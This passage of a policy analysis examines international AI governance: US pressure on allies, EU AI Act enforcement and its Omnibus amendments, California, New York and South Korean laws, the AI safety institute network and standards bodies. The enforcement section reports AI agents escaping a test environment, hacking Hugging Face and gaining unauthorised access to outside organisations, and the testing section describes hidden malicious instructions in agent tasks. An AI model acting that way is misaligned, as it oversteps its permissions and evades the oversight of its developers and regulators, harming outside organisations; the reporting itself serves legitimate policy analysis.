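| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU | Yes | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada | No | No | Yes |

Australia and Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration less than two months after calling for compulsory tests, so they evidently see no contradiction between the two. The EU joined Pax Silica and, less than two weeks later, spoke in support of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Its representative called the meeting "a unique moment" (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

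Britain, Japan and India may not have signed the September call because closeness to Washington has made them more cautious. The evidence for this is weak. China and France did not sign either, and France was preparing its own initiative, the Paris call for AI safety and security, which was published on 9 November (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). In the same week as the September call, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

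Pax Silica mostly serves another purpose, but it could help AI governance by making frontier models harder to steal. If thieves copied a model's weights, no safety rule could be enforced on the copy.

Pax Silica competes with safety coordination over the direction of policy. When a minister signs a text in favour of "pro-growth" regulation, industry lobbyists can quote it against a testing law. Pax Silica also has an advantage because it offers investment and access to technology, while safety agreements mostly impose costs now and offer protection later. The Paris call shows how modest those agreements still are. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised to have ways of shutting their systems down, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

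### The letter about choosing sides

American officials came closer to open pressure in August 2026. In a draft letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement, the State Department warned that they could not belong to both the American group, Pax Silica, and China's, because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, explains that Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in chips, prompted the warning by joining China's organisation after joining the American one in June.

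It isn't clear whether Washington sent the letter, but Reuters published its contents on 14 August, so every government concerned knew about the warning. The warning did not stop WAICO, the Chinese group, from gaining nine founding members between July and November, though this is only a rough sign of its effect because some of them may never have been on the American list.

The penalty in the draft letter was exclusion from Pax Silica. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a sympathetic analysis by Bean, says critics have called the group non-binding and unfocused. A country would lose little by being excluded from such a group. The shipping threats were far more specific. A small country that earns fees by registering foreign ships could easily work out what it would lose if American ports turned those ships away. European companies had made a similar calculation over Iran, when they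 gave up trade there to keep their American business.

A penalty also works better when the targets face it alone. In 2003, EU countries prepared to retaliate together against US steel tariffs, and President Bush lifted them. Supporters of the shipping framework had no joint plan to compensate a country that lost access to American ports, or to retaliate on its behalf. The other G7 countries were strong enough to retaliate against section 899, but a tax war would have cost them much more than the exemption did.

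It also mattered whether a rule was already law. Opponents of the shipping framework only had to prevent one more vote, and governments that gave way could say they were taking more time. The minimum tax was already law in dozens of countries, and EU members could repeal their common tax directive only by unanimous agreement. Washington had to bargain for an exemption, and the rest of the system stayed in place.

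Most proposals for strict international AI rules are closer to the shipping framework. The September call has no legal force, and supporters of a testing treaty would have to win over governments one by one while Washington offered each of them chips, investment and access to models. Washington has threatened tariffs over the EU's digital laws, but it has not yet threatened to ban ships or raise taxes over an AI safety agreement. It has had little reason to, because no such agreement so far would cost an American developer much. The minimum tax drew the heaviest retaliation when other countries were ready to collect money from American companies without Washington's consent, and an AI treaty that applied to American developers in the same way would probably provoke a similar response.

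## Using market access to bind foreign AI developers

The European Union already applies its AI Act to American developers without the US government's consent. As the law firm Cooley explains, the Act covers any company that places AI on the EU market, so a developer can avoid it only by giving up about 450 million potential customers.

The EU can use market access to impose costs on a foreign developer only up to what the European market is worth to that developer. Suppose a developer makes €2 billion a year in profit from European customers. If EU rules cost it €300 million, it will comply. If they cost it €3 billion, perhaps because it had to delay its newest model worldwide, it would do better to leave. The limit is often lower than the market's full value, because the developer might find a cheaper alternative to leaving, such as delaying the model only in Europe.

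### Bradford's conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how EU rules spread abroad. Companies adopt the rules to sell in the EU, then find it easier to follow them everywhere. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers around the world. Other governments may then copy the law.

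Bradford's 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*, sets out five conditions for a regulator's rules to spread beyond its own market. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. Whatever it regulates must be unable to move to another jurisdiction. Companies must also find it impractical to make separate versions for different markets.

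The EU produces about a sixth of the world's output, so its market is large enough to give it leverage over foreign AI developers. But banning a frontier model would also hurt European customers. Shops can easily replace a banned American toy, but a hospital that has built its software on an American model would probably have to settle for a weaker one, so the threat of a ban is harder to believe.

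Moving its headquarters or data centres doesn't free a developer from EU rules on what it sells in Europe, because its customers are still there. Training and research are harder for the EU to control, because American companies already do most of that work outside Europe.

Developers can tailor frontier models to individual markets only in part. Training is so expensive that no company would do a second run just for Europe. Since there is only one set of weights, customers everywhere benefit if European rules lead a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or protect its weights from theft. But release dates, content filters and labels can easily differ by country.

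The remaining conditions are political will and the capacity to enforce. The Act as written is strict compared with US federal law, which does not require developers to test their models for severe risks. But both political will and enforcement capacity have looked less secure since the Act's rules for AI models began to apply in 2025.

### What the Act requires of developers

The EU rules that matter most for frontier AI cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

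Developers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, even if the models are open-source. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The developer must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it doesn't need permission to release the model.

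For the first year the Commission could not enforce these rules. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion, and could lose more if it were shut out of the European market.

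### The code of practice

The Act contains little detail on how to test a model or how much risk is too much. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that fills in some of this detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. They must consider at least four dangers: help with biological and similar weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each developer writes a framework that states which risks it will accept and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model. It must normally also let outside experts evaluate the model. It must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

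About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

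Meta still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signing doesn't prove compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* notes that only formal European standards can create a legal presumption that a developer complies, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

The EU's code repeats some of the promises developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit, but it supports a law that a regulator enforces. This makes those promises harder for companies to drop, whatever the US government thinks of them.

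### The first enforcement test

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

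Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office its first difficult case. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office reportedly found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

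The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not fined either company or restricted its models. Formal investigations could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

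The Act may not cover what happened. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, while legal experts questioned whether the law covers them.

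The Commission's argument is probably stronger for a model that was already on sale in the EU, because its developer must keep managing the model's risks and could hardly escape that duty by calling one use a test. If the model had never been on the market, Article 2 seems to describe the situation almost exactly. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), but a court might disagree.

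The dispute matters beyond these two incidents because a developer could keep its most capable model for its own staff and sell only weaker ones. The Act's preamble suggests that the duties don't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. But an internal model can still escape or be stolen.

### Other ways out

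Companies have already shown that they are willing to withhold or delay products in Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its Llama models that handle images there, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed AI features for European iPhones until 2025, and OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU almost three months after the United States. Apple blamed the EU's competition law, and Meta's complaint was mainly about data protection, so these cases don't show that the AI Act causes companies to withhold or delay products.

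Withholding a model from Europe also does little to protect Europeans from the worst risks. If a developer sold an untested model only in America, criminals there could still use it to attack a European hospital. The same problem arises if a company makes a safer version just for Europe. European users would be better protected from bad medical advice, but someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could use the version sold elsewhere.

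A developer with no business in Europe has even less to fear. Suppose a Chinese company puts an open-weight model online and earns nothing from European users. If the Commission decided that this counted as placing the model on the EU market, it could fine the company up to €15 million, even if that exceeded 3% of its turnover. Collecting the fine would be difficult if the company had no European assets, and copies of the model would remain in circulation.

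Even when a company has a large European business, the Commission needs specialists who can judge whether a safety test was any good. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. In the letter, which Uuk summarises, they asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

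A small staff can enforce a law if companies fear the penalties, and the AI Office can hire outside experts. But the office depends heavily on the developers' cooperation, because their main laboratories are in the United States. If Washington told them not to let foreign inspectors examine a model, they would have to choose between obeying Washington and obeying the EU. European companies faced a similar choice over Iran, and most chose the US market because it was larger.

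### How the EU weakened its own law

The EU can also reverse course. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, reached a deal in May 2026. Mondaq reported that they had hoped to finish in April but disagreed about AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply.

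High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, for example by determining who gets a job or a loan. The table compares the original Act with the Commission's proposal and the final text.

| Subject | Original Act | Proposal, November 2025 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | When standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
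| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028, with machinery mostly under its own law |
| Hidden marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it but need not guarantee a level |
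| AI-made sexual images of real people without consent, and child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | No delay | No delay |

The Omnibus therefore left the duties for frontier developers almost unchanged. The main change to the code of practice is that the Commission can no longer make it generally binding by a formal act. The Omnibus even strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can inspect such a company's premises in the EU and fine the company daily for refusing to cooperate.

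Judged by content, the EU weakened protection against unfair hiring software more than protection against dangerous frontier models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) maintains that the Omnibus keeps the law's main provisions. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. She is right that most of the high-risk rules survive, but people who lose a job or a loan to a faulty system in the meantime go without the protection the Act promised them.

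### Why the EU changed its mind

The official explanation for the delay is that the standards companies need to comply were late. The evidence supports this. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. National regulators were late too. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. Without the delay, companies would have faced fines before they had an agreed way to comply.

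But late standards were no reason to weaken the duty on staff knowledge or to move machinery out of most of the Act. Industry lobbying explains these changes better. Manufacturers had complained of having to follow two sets of safety rules, and the Commission's proposal did not include the machinery change.

Lobbying probably also made the delay easier to accept. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission's spokesman ruled out a pause, but the Commission proposed one four months later. The companies had also asked to delay the rules for general-purpose models, but did not get that delay.

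The United States also applied pressure. In April 2025 its diplomats urged the Commission not to adopt the code of practice as it stood, and in August Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in EU digital law, but the Commission had already published its proposal.

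The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models, which apply most directly to American frontier developers, and delayed rules that many European manufacturers disliked. This suggests that American pressure was not the main cause of the delay, since it would probably have led the EU to weaken the general-purpose rules first. American threats may still have strengthened opposition to regulation. They could also influence enforcement, which is harder to see from outside because the Commission can quietly decide not to open a case.

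The EU cannot reverse its policy as easily as a government in which one person can revoke an order, because only the Commission can propose a change to the AI Act, and both Parliament and the Council must agree. Yet the Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to final signature. A more hostile Parliament and Council could use the same procedure to weaken the rules for frontier models. Once companies expected this, they would have little reason to keep investing in compliance.

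For now, European leaders seem to want more international rules. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement in November 2026, after Trump's party lost control of both chambers of Congress. But a government will find it harder to persuade other countries to adopt strict rules if it keeps postponing its own.

### California, New York and South Korea

If the EU weakened its rules for frontier models, some developers would still have similar duties elsewhere. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and South Korea's AI Basic Act since 22 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after bringing it closer to California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

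| Law | Developers with the main safety duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
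| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Those with highly advanced models at or above 10²⁶ operations | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

The California and New York laws overlap heavily with the safety chapter of the EU code. All three require large developers to write a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and report serious incidents. A developer can use much of the same work for all of them, so repealing any one law would spare it little work. The two state laws also make developers publish their frameworks, so outsiders can compare what companies promise with what they do.

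The EU code is stricter in some respects. It usually requires outside evaluation, while California lets developers decide whether to use outside evaluators as long as they explain their approach. Neither state has the Commission's power to take a model off the market. State fines are also less likely to deter a large company, since $1 million is 0.01% of $10 billion in yearly revenue.

European law may not cover models that a company uses only internally, but California's does. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow, though. A loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

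The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while New York will allow 72 hours. A company that wanted a single procedure would have to use the shortest applicable deadline, which gives the strictest rule some influence outside its own territory.

South Korea's law requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for handling incidents. Large foreign companies must also appoint a representative in the country. The law adds much less pressure than the others because its fines are tiny and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. South Korea is also a smaller market and depends on the United States for defence, so it would struggle to resist American objections alone. Its law is more useful as evidence that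 governments outside Europe are willing to make some of these duties binding than as a source of pressure on developers.

### Whether Washington can override the states

Congress can override the state laws but not the EU's Act. In 2025, congressional Republicans proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws his administration considered burdensome. The government could argue that a state law interferes with trade between states, or that forcing companies to publish safety information violates their freedom of speech. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were written with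 such challenges in mind and mostly require disclosure, but courts could still strike down parts of them.

Congress seems unlikely to override the two laws soon. None of the three major federal bills before it in December 2026 would displace stronger state rules, and Democrats, who are more sympathetic to state AI laws, will control both chambers from January. The risk would return if Democrats accepted an override in exchange for a federal safety law. That could be worthwhile if the federal law were stricter than the state laws and Congress kept it in place. But if a later Congress repealed the safety duties and left the override, California could not simply bring its own law back.

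American developers would still have to give the AI Office their safety frameworks and incident reports if they sold models with systemic risk in Europe. But they would no longer have to tell California about the dangers of models they used only internally, and the European Commission might have no legal right to request that information.

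## Shared technical standards and overlapping expert bodies

A developer that has to satisfy regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Seoul would rather test a model once than three times, and the regulators would prefer results they can compare. Both therefore have an interest in common technical standards, even if the regulators disagree with one another's laws. Most of these standards have no legal force, so a government could drop one quickly, but doing so would usually hurt that government more than anyone else.

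### Shared methods and shared limits

In the ten-state example, each state earned 15 while all ten restrained themselves, and a state that stopped earned 18. With a shared technical standard, a state that leaves on its own can end up worse off. Suppose ten governments test AI models and can use either method A or method B, which cost the same. Each government gains 1 for every other government that uses its method, because it can rely on their results instead of repeating the tests. If all ten use A, each gains 9. One government would get an extra 2 from using B, perhaps because its own scientists designed it. Switching alone would give it 2 instead of 9, so it keeps using A.

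| Problem | Each state earns if all ten cooperate | A state that deviates alone earns | Gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly restraint | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| Common test method | 9 | 2 | −7 |

Political scientists call the choice of a common method a coordination problem. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticised the habit of treating every obstacle to cooperation as a prisoners' dilemma, the textbook case in which each party gains by deviating. Barrett, in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, similarly found that states struggle to enforce costly promises but coordinate fairly easily.

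States may still struggle to agree on a standard, because each wants the others to adopt its own. James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states bargain harder over an agreement that will last, because the side with the worse terms has to live with them for longer.

A large state can also change the shared standard. Suppose one government's results are worth 10 to each of the others, because it alone can examine most of the leading models. If it switches to B, each of the other nine can stay with A and gain 8, or follow and gain at least 10, so they follow. If the government that switched is the one that prefers B, it ends up with 11 instead of 9. All ten still share a standard, but if B misses some dangerous abilities, their safety testing has become worse.

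International coordination protects shared methods for testing AI models much better than it protects limits on releasing them. Governments can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability, as they agreed on the length of a metre, because they all benefit from a common standard. A promise not to release any model above a certain score is harder to maintain, because a government may gain by letting its own companies break it.

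### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a good test of this reasoning because the United States founded it and later opposed many of its aims. Its members first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which chaired the network.

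At the launch, according to a fact sheet from the US standards agency, NIST (2024), the members adopted a mission statement about "AI safety risks and mitigations" and announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. They also agreed to build a shared scientific basis for assessing the risks of advanced AI. American, British and Singaporean specialists had already led a first joint test, of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could change the results.

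The United States then stopped taking part in the joint tests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the other nine members as participants in the second test. That test, published in February 2025, checked whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The same nine ran the third test, published in July. But the department reported that an American representative attended the network's meeting in Vancouver that month.

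*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test, which covered AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). Some tasks directly asked an agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, agents behaved safely on about 40% of the English tasks, and the better of the two agents reached only about 57% in its best language.

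Two other models marked the agents' behaviour. They disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. Two governments could therefore test the same agent and reach different conclusions because only one of them paid for human markers. A common method helps avoid this, even when governments disagree about how dangerous AI is.

In December 2025, after a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

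The new name was probably a concession to Washington, though no member has publicly called it one. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) cites the view that the term "AI safety" had been "poisoned" in American politics. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier in 2025. In May 2026, NIST also removed the word from the name of its AI consortium, which helps develop guidelines (The National, 2026).

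The US stayed in the network when Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 other bodies. Five weeks later, in February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said CAISI's participation was meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

### What the network kept and gave up

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start and should report how uncertain their results are. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they had not agreed whether an evaluation should use a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm.

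The network's first full guidance followed in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that software marks without a human judging each answer. It recommends that evaluators try out their instructions to the model on a handful of questions, refine the instructions on perhaps 70 to 80% of the rest, and use the remainder only for the final score. Otherwise they might tune the instructions to the questions being scored and overestimate the model's ability. It also recommends recording whether the model's safeguards were on and looking for signs that the model had detected that it was being tested.

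This is useful advice, but it leaves out much of what a safety regulator needs. The guidance doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps someone do harm, or tests of how likely it is to misbehave. It mostly leaves agents to other documents, though the members plan to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It also doesn't discuss how to interpret results, so two governments could follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

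The network arguably kept the United States involved by avoiding the subjects on which they disagreed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further, saying that the American withdrawal from joint testing had made the network's coordination "increasingly nominal". That seems too harsh, because the July guidance builds on a NIST draft, and CAISI wrote a paper with the British institute on how to analyse test records. The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 together that summer, though outside the network's joint exercises.

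The bargain looks worthwhile as long as the members work elsewhere on the dangers of AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* finds that the British institute's basic aims did not change when its name did. The EU can also use the network's methods, because its code of practice requires developers to run valid and reproducible evaluations, and the AI Office needs a way to judge them. If the other members had insisted on a common definition of unacceptable risk, they might have got neither the definition nor American help with the methods.

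The nine could probably continue without the United States, because they have already run two joint tests without it. They would find it harder to replace American access to unreleased models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and Europe's late standards

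A change of government threatens the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 even less, because governments don't control it. ISO and the IEC, two international organisations whose members are national standards bodies, published it in December 2023. The American member of ISO, the American National Standards Institute, is a private non-profit that also runs the secretariat of the international committee on AI standards. A president could tell federal scientists to stop attending the committee's meetings, but company engineers would still attend.

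A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must adopt an AI policy, make particular people responsible for it, assess the risks and effects of its systems, and audit itself. Outside auditors can certify compliance, usually for three years with yearly checks. Anthropic, Microsoft and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google have obtained certificates for at least some of their products. Business customers like to see a certificate before they buy, which gives companies a reason to keep it regardless of US government policy on AI safety.

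But the standard covers only how a company makes decisions. It does not require developers to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, or define which models are too dangerous to release. A developer could in principle release a dangerous model and keep its certificate if it had assessed the risk and recorded who accepted it.

The AI Act needs more demanding standards than ISO/IEC 42001 because it protects people's health, safety and rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company choose many of its own objectives. The Commission therefore asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write separate standards on subjects such as risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity. Once the Commission has accepted these "harmonised" standards, following them creates a legal presumption of compliance.

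These standards were so late that the EU postponed the duties that depended on them. Drafting is slow because many experts from companies, governments and campaign groups have to agree, and because it is hard to turn a right such as non-discrimination into a technical specification. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the final vote if it had already passed an earlier round of consultation and voting. The delay had little to do with Washington, but it shows that opponents who can't change a law of this kind can still benefit if the standards arrive late or weak.

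The US government has good reason to stay involved in international standards, even though it rejects global governance of AI. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced a new mandate for CAISI, which includes resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". Under WTO rules, members should base their technical regulations on international standards unless those standards would be ineffective, so the United States could cite a weak international standard in a complaint about a stricter European one. A state that wants to weaken AI rules could stay in the standards bodies and lead others to follow it, as the large government did in the example above when it switched to B.

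### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers lists 11 actions, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents. On 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, the OECD opened a system for companies to report how they carry out the code. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to take part, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

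The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also telecommunications companies, advisers and universities, so not all the reports came from frontier developers (Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025)). The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework on 28 May 2026 to attract smaller companies. Its next review will cover reports that arrived by 1 September.

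American developers kept reporting to the OECD after their government had lost interest in such commitments. Reporting took little work because they could reuse existing material, and they can use one public report to answer questions from many governments. But the OECD doesn't certify what companies write. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, some companies described a particular model, others described the company as a whole, and some marked questions as "not applicable", so the reports are hard to compare. Adding smaller companies to the list won't provide more information about the most dangerous models.

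### The Basel III bank rules

Bank regulation has had shared standards for much longer than AI regulation has, and the United States has recently softened its version of them. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 countries and territories, sets standards for how much capital a bank should have. Capital is money from shareholders and similar sources that can absorb losses. The committee's standards have no legal force. US regulators write the country's capital rules and often model them on Basel agreements (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

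After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee agreed on Basel III. It requires banks to hold core capital worth at least 4.5% of their risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. The members put these minimums into their own rules. In December 2017 they agreed on a final part, the "endgame", which limits how far banks can use their own models to make their assets look safer. It was due to start in January 2022, but the committee postponed it by a year because of the pandemic.

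American regulators did not propose rules for the final part until July 2023. The proposal would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 20%, according to Coalition Greenwich, a consultancy. The banks lobbied hard against it. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michael Barr, outlined a softer version with an increase of about 9%. On 19 March 2026 the regulators issued what Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls a second full attempt.

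The 2026 proposals would lower core capital requirements for the largest banks by 4.8%, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. For a large bank required to hold $100 billion of core capital, the requirement would have risen to about $120 billion under the 2023 plan and $109 billion under the 2024 plan, but would fall to about $95 billion under the 2026 proposals. This comparison is rough because the three estimates cover slightly different banks and rules. Together with other recent changes, the proposals would lower required capital by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*, which uses a slightly broader measure of capital.

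The EU and Britain did not want their banks to follow stricter rules than American competitors. The EU applied most of the final part from January 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risks to January 2026, and then to January 2027, saying it wanted fair international competition for its banks. Britain moved its start date from January 2025 to July 2025, then to January 2026. In January 2025 it postponed the start again, to January 2027, citing competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about American plans. It later gave banks until January 2028 to apply the rules on using their own models for trading risks.

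The Basel Committee has clearly survived as an institution, and its text hasn't changed. The national rules based on the 2017 agreement are later or weaker than members promised. But the 2010 minimums remain in force in the United States, the EU and Britain, so the standard still has considerable effect.

Basel III sets a common way to measure bank capital and a minimum amount that banks must hold. Investors and supervisors everywhere compare banks by the same kind of capital ratio, so a country that invented its own would make its banks harder to trust. The minimum amount is harder to maintain, because each extra billion in capital can put a bank at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. The United States began softening its capital requirements under Biden, which suggests that lobbying can weaken a costly standard even without a change of government.

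The committee discourages backsliding mainly by reviewing its members' rules and publishing grades. In 2014 it gave the EU the second-lowest of four grades, but the EU kept several of the exceptions that the committee had criticised. If an AI body graded countries' testing rules, a government that thought strict tests were slowing its companies down could similarly disregard some of its criticism.

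### One central body or many

The AI network, the standards committees, the OECD, the UN panel and the EU do partly overlapping work. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) regard this overlap as a strength. They compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one connection fails. They consider plans for a single AI authority premature. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman have called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

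Overlapping bodies offer less protection when the same event can damage all of them. Suppose each of three bodies has a 30% chance of giving up its safety work after a reversal. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three give it up is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three rely on the same government, the probability could be as high as 30%. AI governance falls between these cases because the United States is an important member of the network, the G7 and the OECD, but the EU can enforce its AI Act without American consent.

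A backup organisation also helps only if it can do the job of the one it replaces. Several organisations could take over writing principles or test methods, which is the work governments find easiest to agree on. But none could replace the European Commission if it stopped enforcing the AI Act, because no other organisation can fine a developer or remove a model from the European market.

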